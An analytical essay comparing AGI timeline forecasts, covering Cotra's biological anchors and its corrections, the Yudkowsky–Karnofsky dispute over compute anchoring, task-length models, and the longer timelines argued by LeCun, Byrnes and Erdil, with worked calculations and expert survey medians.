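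Alexander says that when Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, he got a date of 2030 for AGI. Crox's article describes two changes. He first entered the faster growth in compute and methods (rounded to about 12 times a year in total), which moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He then lowered the compute requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, which would have moved the date to 2032 on its own. Together, the changes gave late 2028. His average across scenarios, some with slower growth, was about 2030.

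For the lower requirement, Crox guessed that companies could use the AI systems of late 2024 to automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and estimated that training one of those systems took about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute, so going from 2.5% to 100% takes a little over 5.

Both starting numbers are uncertain. Crox cites a METR test on which the best models of the time scored about as well as human researchers given four hours, but he admits that the percentage is hard to support with evidence and gives a range of 1% to 10%. He guessed the size of OpenAI's o1 from the price of access to it.

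We can check how much the judgement matters by starting from Grok 4. If methods improved threefold a year from 2022 to 2025, its training run was equivalent to about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP with 2022 methods. If effective compute then grew 10.7-fold a year, it would reach 2 × 10^32 FLOP in the middle of 2029 and 10^36 in early 2033. Growth is so fast that raising the requirement by a factor of 5,000 delays the date by less than four years.

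Crox also tried a deliberately pessimistic scenario, in which 2024 systems can do only 1% of AI research tasks and getting to 100% takes 8 orders of magnitude instead of 6. Methods improve by a factor of 1.5 a year, and growth in physical compute slows to the same rate by the early 2030s. AI still automates nearly all tasks in about 2036, only 14 or 15 years after training runs passed 10^24 FLOP. He describes this as a world where deep learning hits a wall and companies spend far less than the trend suggests.

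Alexander observes that the corrected date of 2030 matches current expectations, but this is agreement between forecasts, not a successful prediction. So far, events have tested the growth rates in these models more than the compute requirement, for which they have only ruled out some low values.

### Warnings about the parameters

Soon after Cotra's report came out, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist complained that its elaborate model obscured its dependence on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers can eventually afford to meet almost any compute requirement. He added, almost as an aside, that readers should take the results with "an even bigger grain of salt" because Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

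He picked the wrong main target, but he was right that a single parameter could decide the outcome. The table repeats the rough calculation for Cotra's median, which she reaches when effective compute is equivalent to about 6 × 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods. It changes only the growth rates and again applies no ceilings.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Physical compute | Median |
|---|---|---|
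| 1.26 times (halving every three years) | Cotra's forecast | 2052 |
| 1.7 times (Hernandez and Brown's measurement) | Cotra's forecast | 2041 |
| 3 times | Cotra's forecast | 2034 |
| 3 times | 3.6 times a year from 2025 | 2031 or 2032 |

Correcting the gain from methods brings the median forward by 18 years. Correcting physical compute after that changes it by only two or three years. This supports Alexander's claim that fixing one parameter would have brought Cotra's forecast close to what people expect now. Unlike Crox's correction, correcting the gain from methods doesn't involve lowering the compute requirement.

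The second row also shows that Cotra's own adjustment added about eleven years to her forecast. She chose a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown had measured because she doubted that gains on image classifiers would fully carry over. The adjustment seems sensible, though she warned that some readers would want to adjust the other way.

Hobbhahn thought the fixed rates in Cotra's model distorted its central estimate and also made it overconfident. He correctly guessed that methods would improve faster than she assumed, though he had two more years of data. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical forecast. If she had allowed methods to improve by anywhere from a factor of 1.26 to 3 a year, her median could have fallen anywhere from 2034 to 2052, even without any doubt about how much compute AGI would require.

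A reader of *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* suggested a less innocent explanation. He thought that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have changed some other parameter to keep the answer respectable. He pointed out that when she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she gave several reasons but attributed the change mostly to thinking and talking with people rather than to events. He said he didn't suspect deliberate deception. Alexander replied that he believed this explanation less after looking into it, because Cotra had only one study of algorithmic progress to rely on.

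That reply is too strong, since Cotra also knew of Grace's survey and had considerable freedom in adjusting the numbers. But there isn't much evidence for the accusation either. She published the adjustment and her doubts about it, which is why critics could find the problem.

Anyone who wants a later date can also get one by adjusting the parameters. So many of them are uncertain that making several a little more pessimistic can produce a thirty-year lag. A useful check is to ask which of those changes the person would defend on its own.

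### Task length in place of compute

The AI Futures Project's models start from the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes people, so they don't have to guess how much compute AGI needs. They project this length forward until AI can do all the coding at an AI company. The next stage is AI with good "research taste", the judgement to choose worthwhile experiments and interpret the results, followed by an intelligence explosion. Research speeds up along the way as AI does more of it.

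In the simplest version of the first stage:

years to automated coding = doubling time × log2(required length / current length)

Suppose AI can complete tasks that take people an eight-hour working day, and this length doubles every five months. According to Alexander, the project's team guessed that AI would need to handle tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months before it could seriously improve itself. Three working weeks, or 120 hours, is about four doublings away, which would take 20 months. Three working months, or 500 hours, is about six doublings away, or two and a half years.

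At this rate, a thirty-year delay would mean 72 doublings of task length, making the task longer than the age of the universe. So forecasters can't get a long lag from the model by requiring longer tasks. They would have to expect the trend to slow so much that each doubling takes five years instead of five months, in which case 6 doublings would take thirty years.

The project's forecasts also allow each doubling to come faster than the last. If the first takes five months and each one after that takes 10% less time, even infinitely many doublings take only 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months. The required length then hardly affects the date, since three months and a hundred years are both reached within about four years. The evidence that doublings are speeding up therefore deserves close scrutiny from anyone who doubts the forecast. A detailed critique of the project's earlier timelines model persuaded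 one of the model's authors to promise several changes to the write-up.

Starting from what AI can do has an advantage over starting from the brain. The data already include any delay caused by software, so forecasters don't have to decide when hardware became good enough. Compute still matters, because the trend in task length depends on training runs growing and methods improving. If either slowed, task length would take longer to double.

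A lag is still possible, because success on test tasks may not carry over to real work and because progress may be slow after coding is automated. AI might write excellent code for weeks at a time and still be unable to tell which research ideas are worth pursuing. If it nevertheless made research five times as fast, a thirty-year wait at that stage would mean that 150 years of research at the old pace remained. That is a strong claim, and anyone who expects a thirty-year lag would need to defend it or explain why AI would speed up research by much less.

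## The dispute over anchoring on compute

Compute-anchored forecasts, unlike task-length ones, need an estimate of how much compute AGI takes. In 2021 Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that nobody could guess this well enough to get a date from it. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is written as a series of imagined arguments with opponents including Moravec and Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied that December, and other researchers argued about the essay in its comments.

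### Yudkowsky's premises

Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph available compute, but they have no good measure of the knowledge and know almost nothing about how it changes the compute required. Available compute rises while the compute required falls, so the two should eventually meet, but a graph of available compute alone can't show when.

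Yudkowsky objects to using the brain to estimate how much computation AGI will need. He argues that brains and AIs use computation so differently that the amount one needs is weak evidence of how much the other needs. By comparison, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People can see that this is silly because they know roughly how cells and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains and future AIs use computation, and he thinks that if they learned more, they would reject the comparison of computation too.

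Some differences between brains and chips are already clear. A typical nerve cell can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of things at once, while a chip can perform a billion steps a second, one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one by doing the parallel steps in turn, but the reverse doesn't generally work. Yudkowsky also estimated that the brain's computing is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows. He concluded that a skilled enough designer could build a human-level mind that uses fewer operations than a brain.

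Jacob Cannell, a commenter who had studied the brain's efficiency, thought the half-million figure was almost certainly wrong, but the argument about serial speed doesn't depend on that figure. In any case, the conclusion is about what is possible in principle, not when anyone will be skilled enough to do it.

New ideas also change what compute is good for. In 2007 the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict people's film ratings, averaged the predictions of 107 models. A developer today would probably train one big network, but at the time making networks wider helped little and making them deeper didn't work. Moravec, writing in 1988, could not have known that AI would come to depend on huge training runs. Yudkowsky thought the forecasters of 2020 were in the same position. They had estimated how many parameters and training examples AGI would need, but in his view the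 first AGI might include "a significant component that isn't a neural network".

He also argued that such forecasts had a poor record. Moravec's had failed, he said, and so had his own. In 1999, aged nineteen, he had called 2020 the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humans. Around 2006, someone online had estimated that evolution used about 10^43 operations and said that AGI therefore wasn't coming soon. Cotra's median was thirty years ahead, which fitted Platt's law that AI forecasts put strong AI thirty years away.

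This is the weakest of Yudkowsky's premises. Moravec's later dates for human-level machines run to 2038 or 2040, so they haven't failed yet, and Yudkowsky conceded that Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 might still prove right. Karnofsky's own median was about 2060, some twenty years after Moravec's later dates, but he still thought Moravec's forecast looked impressive beside the common belief in 1988 that human-level AI was nowhere near.

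Yudkowsky's last premise was that somebody would find a method that needed less compute before the forecast date, because "knowledge is a ratchet that usually only turns one way". In Cotra's typical case, developers make about 10^13 updates to a network of 3 × 10^14 parameters. He was sure that nobody building AGI in 2040 would do that, because they would have had twenty years to look for something better. He mentioned mixture-of-experts, which divides a network into parts and uses only some of them for each input, as a modest change that could upset the calculation. He doubted that the technique would succeed, but it has since become common in large models, including DeepSeek-V3.

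Cotra did allow for steady improvement in methods, but when Yudkowsky applied her rate to the past, it implied that a design from before the transformer could match GPT-2 with only about twice the compute, which he found absurd. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments support him, since their LSTMs needed at least eight times as much compute as a transformer. Assuming a faster rate of improvement fixes part of the problem, but it doesn't answer Kosoy's question of whether any amount of compute would let the old methods match the new ones.

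He did offer one way to use the biological figures, though he called it "nothing but a clever argument". For someone with no knowledge of how to design a mind, the route to AGI that takes the least compute might be to rerun evolution, while someone with perfect knowledge might need no more compute than a single brain uses. Gradient descent, the method of small corrections that trains neural networks, had already reduced the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude from the evolution figure, and he expected later ideas to reduce it further.

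### Earlier or later

Yudkowsky expected AGI well before 2050. He declined to name a year because he thought any number he wrote down would be worse than his intuition. However, Alexander's *Biological Anchors* mentions that Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Others share Yudkowsky's premise that AGI depends on ideas nobody has had yet, but conclude that it is further away than Cotra thought.

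Both conclusions can follow, because the premise leaves open how soon the ideas will come and whether known methods would eventually work without them. Suppose known methods become affordable in 2052, Cotra's median. Suppose also that from the start of 2022 there is a fixed chance each year that somebody finds a better method, one that developers can afford at once. AGI arrives by whichever route is ready first:

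| Yearly chance of a better method | Median date if known methods are enough in 2052 | Median date if known methods are never enough |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2031 | 2031 |
| 3% | 2044 | 2044 |
| 1% | 2052 | 2090 |

If known methods would be enough for AGI, a slow search for new ideas can't delay it past 2052, and a fast one would bring it forward. If they would never be enough, the date depends on how long the search takes. Anyone who expects AGI after 2052 therefore has to believe both that known methods fall short and that their replacement will be slow to arrive. Yudkowsky thought known methods would probably fall short, but he disagreed with the pessimists about how long the replacement would take.

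Doubt doesn't by itself favour a later date. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character called Humbali says that anyone unsure of a short forecast should shift it towards 2050. Yudkowsky replies with the example of someone whose median is 50,000 years away. That forecast is extremely spread out, so it ought to be very humble, yet it implies about 99% confidence that there will be no AGI in the next thousand years. The reply applies equally to people who infer from "compute can't tell us the date" that AGI must be decades off. Rejecting a compute estimate removes one reason for expecting AGI at a particular time, but anyone who rejects it still needs a reason for the date they prefer.

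### A bound instead of a date

Karnofsky thought most of the criticism targeted an assumption Cotra hadn't made. Her model estimates when one expensive route to AGI will become affordable, by which time somebody may well have taken it or found a cheaper one. It doesn't require engineers to build AGI the way evolution built the brain, or even to use the methods of 2020.

Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* treats Cotra's model as an upper bound on when AGI will arrive. Similarly, a walker twelve miles from the next town can expect to arrive within about five hours, even if she hopes for a lift. Her estimate doesn't predict when a car will come, and it's wrong if the road is flooded. On this reading, methods that need less compute are no objection to the model, and Yudkowsky's ratchet is a reason to think the bound will hold.

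Yudkowsky and Karnofsky mainly disagreed about whether the architecture could produce human intelligence at all. Yudkowsky imagined Open Philanthropy asking whether the calculation provides at least a "soft upper bound". He replied that this assumes the architecture can do so, which he considered "not only tentative but probably false". Karnofsky considered a slightly modified version of the assumption "tentative and probably true". He expected something not far from GPT to be a strong contender, given the compute and decades of extra work on training it. Neither man had much evidence, since nobody had trained a model close to the size in question.

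The imaginary Open Philanthropy then rightly objects that if the estimate is predictably too late, it is an upper bound, so Yudkowsky can't also say that it fails as one. He admits "there's some justice to that" and separates his claim that the method gives very little information about when AGI will arrive from his claim that Cotra's dates look too late given his own picture of AI. This weakens the essay as a case for early AGI, because a reader persuaded only that the method is bad still has no estimate of when AGI will arrive.

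The bounding interpretation also has a problem, because Cotra treated her curve as a central estimate, and the same year can't be both a central estimate and an upper bound. She thought the model would overstate the chance of transformative AI in years as near as 2025 and understate it in years as distant as 2075, so it is most useful as a bound for distant years. The model gives almost an 80% chance by 2100, which seriously challenges the view that AGI is centuries away but is little help in choosing between 2035 and 2055.

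#### When a comparison with the brain is worth making

Karnofsky replied to the 20-watt example that he would be interested in a forecast based on power if wasted power could be excluded, if AI systematically improved as it used more power, and if machines were only now approaching the brain's level of power use and only now managing tasks like vision and speech. He would also need there to be no better measure. He thought computation met these conditions and power didn't.

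This is a good reply because it bases the choice of measure on machines people can observe, and performance has kept improving with compute since he wrote. But the conditions show only that compute is worth measuring, not that the brain's amount is the right amount. Training runs passed the brain-lifetime threshold years ago without producing anything that most people called AGI.

Karnofsky also thought the total computation used by evolution was relevant as an upper limit, since people should be able to use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. One commenter objected that evolution and human research search for minds so differently that the computation needed for one is no guide to the computation needed for the other. Cannell pointed out that the two searches aren't independent, because researchers can study the brain and copy what they find. Copying can save researchers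 some of evolution's work, but forecasters can't tell from this how much it will save.

### Compute, labour and software

Shulman defended compute-based forecasting with an argument that hardly involves the brain. In a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he wrote that progress in AI had come from compute, researchers' labour and the passage of time, so a good forecast should use all three. Because compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and labour by only a few, he concluded that compute deserved the most careful modelling, especially since some software gains had themselves resulted from more compute.

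He used compute more to spread probability across years than to pick one. The total compute used by evolution rules out the most extreme estimates of what AGI requires, and a network smaller than an insect's brain is unlikely to be enough. Between these limits, the chance of AGI in a given year depends on how many new orders of magnitude of compute developers reach that year. If each order of magnitude has a 4% chance of being the one that suffices, compute growth of 10.7 times a year gives about a 4% chance each year, while growth of 1.4 times gives about 0.6%. Rapid growth in spending is therefore a reason to expect AGI during the boom or, if growth stalls first, a long wait.

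Kosoy objected that slow growth in labour doesn't make its contribution small. Researchers produce improvements, which accumulate even if the number of researchers never changes. Suppose a fixed staff makes methods three times as efficient every year, while compute grows 3.6-fold a year. After ten years, methods are about 59,000 times as efficient and compute is about 370,000 times as large, so methods have supplied 46% of the combined gain in orders of magnitude.

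Shulman agreed that growth figures alone can't show whether compute or labour contributed more to progress, because if both had risen together, either could have been responsible. He relied on evidence that separates their effects, such as the chess comparison and what happened when researchers gained access to graphics chips. He thought this evidence showed that hardware contributed more.

Kosoy is right about the logic, and Shulman may well be right about the shares, but the largest input isn't necessarily the one forecasters most need to focus on. Cotra's forecast was wrong mainly about methods, not physical compute. Another commenter had warned of something like this. They accepted that hardware was informative but suggested that software could change the requirement by more than twenty orders of magnitude, and much less predictably.

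#### Cannell's view

Cannell agreed with Shulman about the importance of hardware and thought Yudkowsky had been unfair to Moravec but had a point against Cotra. Chips are approaching the physical limits of ordinary computing, and he thought the brain was at those limits at best. He concluded that hardware must be at or near parity with the brain, so most of the remaining uncertainty about AGI is about software. He added that the important advances in software change how steeply performance rises with compute, so a calculation that scales up a 2020 design and adds a steady yearly gain misses them.

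Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale fits this well. The hardware claim looks sound for running a mind but is less clear for training one. Existing clusters could easily train an AI that learned from as little computation as a person does, but could not come close to supplying 3 × 10^34 FLOP. How much computation training needs depends on the software, so compute could still be scarce after parity.

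On Cannell's view, someone who predicts a thirty-year lag can't derive it from a hardware trend, so they need a reason to think that software research will be that slow. The view doesn't supply a date of its own.

### How much weight a poor estimate deserves

Four years after his essay, Yudkowsky complained in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025) that Open Philanthropy had reached its thirty-year median by invalid reasoning and had let that estimate guide its funding. A former Open Philanthropy grantee replied in the comments that compute-centred forecasting was the worst method available "except all those other approaches". The grantee thought Open Philanthropy looked good in hindsight, because it had put effort into the possibility of AGI within two decades when hardly anyone else took it seriously.

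His defence relied partly on comparisons between natural and human-made machines, like the ones Christiano made for Cotra. If engineers fall short of nature by a similar factor in many fields, the brain gives some idea of how much compute an artificial mind will need. The commenter admitted that the support for this was thin and suggested that researchers test it by settling in advance which quantities to compare, collecting more examples, and checking whether the gap was about the same in 1950 and 2000 as it is now. It would also help to explain why processes as different as evolution and engineering should differ by a constant factor.

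A second commenter questioned whether being the best available argument is good enough. The most detailed model available can still be unlikely to describe what will happen. Suppose somebody has other reasons to put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 40%, and the compute model puts it at 10%. Their forecast should fall only to 38.5% if they think the model has a 5% chance of being basically right, but to 25% if they think it has a 50% chance. The first commenter gave the framework a "medium" probability of being a good one, while Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that Cotra's report hadn't moved his estimate "in the slightest". More biological estimates don't narrow that difference, because Yudkowsky thinks they all share the same mistake.

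### What scaling has settled so far

Yudkowsky's most specific prediction was about GPT. He mostly suspected that if developers scaled up its exact architecture to Cotra's human size, its capabilities would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one might expect of GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and later models are much more capable. This counts against him, but less decisively than it seems to, because developers also changed the data and added new stages of training, and nobody has run the experiment he described.

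In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander judges that scaling has mostly held and that no new paradigm has invalidated the calculation. He finds one important break since Cotra's report, in 2024, when developers started letting models compute for longer before answering. He doesn't think this was the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind, but some of Yudkowsky's defenders do. Yudkowsky wrote that even a relatively small shift would spoil the forecast if it made costs halve faster than every two years. Methods did improve faster than that, threefold a year, and the forecast was spoiled. But Cotra's model can take that rate as an input, so her approach held up better than the values she chose for it.

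Alexander also gives Yudkowsky credit for arguing that AGI would come before 2050, either because deep learning would pay off quickly or because, if it didn't, somebody would invent a replacement in the meantime. Alexander thinks deep learning did pay off quickly and calls the reasoning "basically on the mark". That seems premature, because he was writing in February 2026, before AGI by his own account, and could compare the argument only with other people's expectations. The argument will have been wrong if AGI hasn't arrived by 2050.

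The success of scaling supports Karnofsky and Shulman's view that compute is useful to track, but it hasn't tested the bound. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, training runs will reach Cotra's medium-horizon requirement around the end of 2030, and the amount she gave even odds of being enough in early 2032. If several more years then passed without AGI, those who say an idea is missing would have much better evidence than they have now.

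Even that test needs an agreed finishing line. By Brockman's standard, the bound held easily. By LeCun's, the result isn't in yet.

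## Why some forecasters still expect decades

Few of the people who still expect human-level AI to take a long time claim that capability will lag behind compute. LeCun and Byrnes do, because they think nobody has found the right method. Ege Erdil and others expect compute itself to run short, which would delay AGI without any lag. Surveys of experts give median dates as late as 2050, but the medians don't show why respondents expect AGI to take that long.

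### LeCun's case against language models

In September 2026, LeCun told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that language models are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). These models learn to predict the next word. He thinks a machine also has to learn how the physical world works and what is likely to happen in it.

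Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* quotes an earlier interview in which LeCun described language models as systems with a gigantic memory that don't invent new solutions. That claim is harder to defend now, because if the proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude holds up, a language model has helped solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

His best-known argument compares amounts of data. Kiến Thức's *bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* gives the figures:

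1. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens. At three bytes each, that is 60 terabytes.
2. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, or 58 million seconds.
3. The eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, which adds up to roughly 115 terabytes.

A four-year-old has taken in about twice as much raw data as the model, though far fewer words. LeCun concludes that text leaves out much of what a child learns by watching and acting, so adding more text won't produce human-level AI.

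The comparison shows little beyond the fact that text is a narrow source of experience. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment before, so a byte of visual data probably teaches less than a byte of text. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of those 115 terabytes and still grow up with human intelligence. Developers can also train models on video.

Evidence is mixed on whether a model can learn how a world works just by predicting what comes next. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes two experiments. In 2022, researchers trained a small version of GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The model formed an internal picture of the board and used it to play. In a later experiment, models learned to give nearly flawless driving directions for New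 York, but their internal map of the city was full of impossible routes.

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. It compresses what it observes into a summary and predicts how the summary will change, instead of predicting every word or pixel. A robot using one version moved objects it had never seen. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun left Meta to build such "world models" at his start-up, AMI.

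These systems are at an early stage. Oliver Cameron, who runs another world-model company, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2. GPT-4 came four years after GPT-2, so an early stage doesn't imply decades of work. But suitable data is harder to get than text was, and some start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

LeCun has reportedly guessed that human-level AI would take at least 12 years from his 2022 position paper, and probably much longer. The earliest date would then be 2034, a lag of 12 or 13 years from the brain-lifetime threshold, or 26 from Roadrunner. "Much longer" could mean thirty years, but it doesn't have to.

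Others share some of his doubts but don't expect a long wait. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said there was about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the field had returned to an "age of research", this time with big computers.

### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes goes further than LeCun on hardware. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he writes that language models will never become AGI, by which he means AI that could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He says he won't argue for this and that we should find out fairly soon whether he is right.

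He does argue that a much better learning algorithm exists, because the human cortex already runs one. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he thinks they all start out running more or less the same algorithm. The instructions for building a brain fit in a small genome. Little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, all with the same brain design. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do.

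Byrnes also points to children who grow up without hearing or seeing a grammatical language. Groups of them have created new languages, such as Nicaraguan Sign Language. He doesn't expect a language model to do anything similar if its training text contains no grammar.

Byrnes guesses that training a human-level AI with the right algorithm would take a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4, which was trained that year, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would be about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. AlphaStar used more than that in 2019. If Byrnes is right, compute hasn't been the obstacle for at least seven years.

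Byrnes clearly predicts a lag, but thirty years is near the long end of his range. He expects the new kind of AI in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050, and adds that it could take longer. Counting from 2019, the lag would be 11 to 31 years. He doesn't calculate the range from anything. He supports the early end by noting that language models went from nonexistent in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and he includes the late end because he thinks nobody can confidently rule out 2050.

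An obvious objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now if it existed. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely arrive many years after they could have, but he gives exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a $1 million prize. If the recent proof is correct, that example now weakens his case. He expects language models to help find the new algorithm only as earlier research software did, and a proof of that importance would suggest they can do more.

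A commenter on the post objected that the first version of the algorithm would be inefficient, so it would work on a huge cluster before it could run on a gaming card. Grok 4's training run used 25,000 times the compute Byrnes thinks is necessary. Researchers could therefore succeed with an algorithm 25,000 times less efficient than the one he has in mind, which should shorten the search.

Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to go from looking irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most. If he's right, the absence of an impressive rival to language models today is very weak evidence that superintelligence is far off, because the rival would look unimpressive until shortly before it became superintelligent.

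### How long the next breakthrough might take

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and asks how long one usually takes. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a years will probably last about a years more. His figures fit this formula:

chance of still waiting after t more years = a / (a + t)

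Transformers appeared in 2017, so by 2026 the field had gone nine years without another advance of that size. The table adds an older starting point to the two he uses.

| AGI needs an advance as big as | Years since | 25% chance by | Even odds by | Chance of waiting over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the transformer (2017) | 9 | 2029 | 2035 | 23% |
| modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 2031 | 2042 | 35% |
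| the multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 2046 | 2085 | 66% |

Alexander emphasises the 25% chance of a breakthrough within three to five years, which is a fair answer to people who say we can stop worrying because AGI needs a new paradigm. But the same formula gives a sizeable chance of a thirty-year wait, and that wait is more likely than not if AGI needs a breakthrough as fundamental as the layered neural network.

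Lindy's law doesn't account for how many people are searching. The number of AI researchers has grown enormously, so Alexander treats the law's dates as an upper bound. He also expects a new method to work soon after its invention. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and large clusters now exist.

His argument has a gap, though, because the next advance as big as the transformer might not be the one AGI needs. If AGI needs three such advances, and each depends on the one before, AGI could still be far off even if the first comes soon.

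### Erdil's shortage of compute

Erdil, who has worked on several estimates of software progress, doesn't attribute the delay to a single missing idea. In 2025 he put his median for the full automation of remote work at around 2045, with about a 30% chance that it happens within ten years. This target is demanding because AI has to take over every job that people can do from home.

He starts from revenue:

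1. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages. That comes to $7.4 trillion a year.
2. Scaling up to the whole world gives about $30 trillion. He lowers this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer remote jobs.
3. If the revenue of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

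Erdil doesn't expect the growth to last. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, then grew a tenth as fast after the dot-com boom. In his preferred forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. He says the exact figure affects the date but not his conclusion, because any slowdown would give a timeline of several decades.

The conclusion depends on the assumed slowdown in growth more than he suggests. Reaching $20 trillion takes roughly seven doublings. If the first takes a year and the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, all seven take about 26 years. If it falls by 20%, they take about 15 years. If it falls by 10%, they take about ten, only three years longer than with no slowdown.

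So far there's no sign of a slowdown. Fortune reported in August 2026, in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had risen 106% in a year. One good year doesn't refute a twenty-year forecast, but any slowdown will come later than Erdil's essay might have suggested.

His other argument concerns the compute needed to run AI workers. According to Moravec's paradox, the tasks that evolution made easy for us, such as seeing and moving, are the hardest for computers. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation. On longer research tasks that involve planning and using tools, Erdil estimated that they are less than ten times faster. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on longer jobs that mix text, images and action.

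He therefore assumes that AI workers will at first need at least as much compute as the people they replace. Eight billion brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform about 10^25 FLOP/s in total. He estimates that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10^26 FLOP/s.

The world's 15 million H100 equivalents could already perform about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Matching all human brains combined would take about 530 times as much compute. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.6 times a year, the world would reach that level in less than seven years, so most of Erdil's twenty years come from expecting growth to slow.

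Erdil's method is close to Moravec's, although he is sometimes grouped with the people who think software will trail hardware. He predicts when work will be automated by estimating when there will be enough compute to do it, and he assumes no lag after that. He gives only about a 10% chance that AI will speed up its own algorithms tenfold within the next decade while compute barely grows, because he thinks researchers need more experiments and real-world data as well as more thinking.

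### Slower growth after the build-out

The case for slower growth rests largely on construction times. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, buy tens of thousands in about six months and build a large data centre in one to two years. Investing $300 billion in compute may require a new chip factory, which takes four to five years to build. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year before investors can see whether the last round paid off.

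OpenAI had about $15 billion of compute when Epoch AI made this estimate, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer construction times, the date moves to about 2035, and average growth falls to about 1.5-fold a year. The estimate is based on typical projects, and some are much faster. For example, xAI built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days.

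A slowdown of this size doesn't produce a thirty-year lag by itself. Suppose spending on training runs grows 1.5-fold a year from mid-2025 and chips improve 1.4-fold a year, so that physical compute grows 2.1-fold a year. If methods keep improving threefold a year, effective compute reaches Cotra's medium-horizon requirement in 2032. If methods improve only 1.3-fold a year because researchers can't run larger experiments, effective compute reaches that requirement in 2038, the long-horizon requirement in 2046, and the evolution requirement in 2053. Only the evolution requirement gives a lag of more than thirty years from the brain-lifetime threshold.

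*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* describes a sharper slowdown but an earlier AGI. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.) It predicts that compute growth will slow after 2028 and again after 2032, as old chips wear out or become obsolete almost as fast as factories can replace them. Transistors no longer shrink much, so the supply of computing power depends on how many lithography machines manufacturers can get.

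The decades in this forecast come after AGI, though the title could easily be misread as predicting that AGI itself is twenty years away. The author expects AGI between 2028 and 2032, but thinks it will learn slowly despite reasoning quickly, because each round of learning requires training a new model for weeks or months. Robots would then have to expand industry until it could supply a thousand times as much compute, which would take until 2044 to 2050. Superintelligence could come at any time before that, and the author gives even odds of a takeoff by 2032.

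A commenter replied that Nvidia had already planned faster chips for 2028 and beyond, and that manufacturers would expand to meet demand. The author answered that the slowdown is relative to the extraordinary growth of 2022 to 2027. The two may not disagree much, since compute can keep growing while its growth rate falls.

### Expert and crowd medians

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median forecast was an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

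The 2050 median applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Their chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about 40%, which puts their overall median later than 2050. The 40% is approximate because it combines medians from two questions. Under the question's terms, AGI also doesn't count as having arrived until most of a panel agrees, which could take some years after the AI exists.

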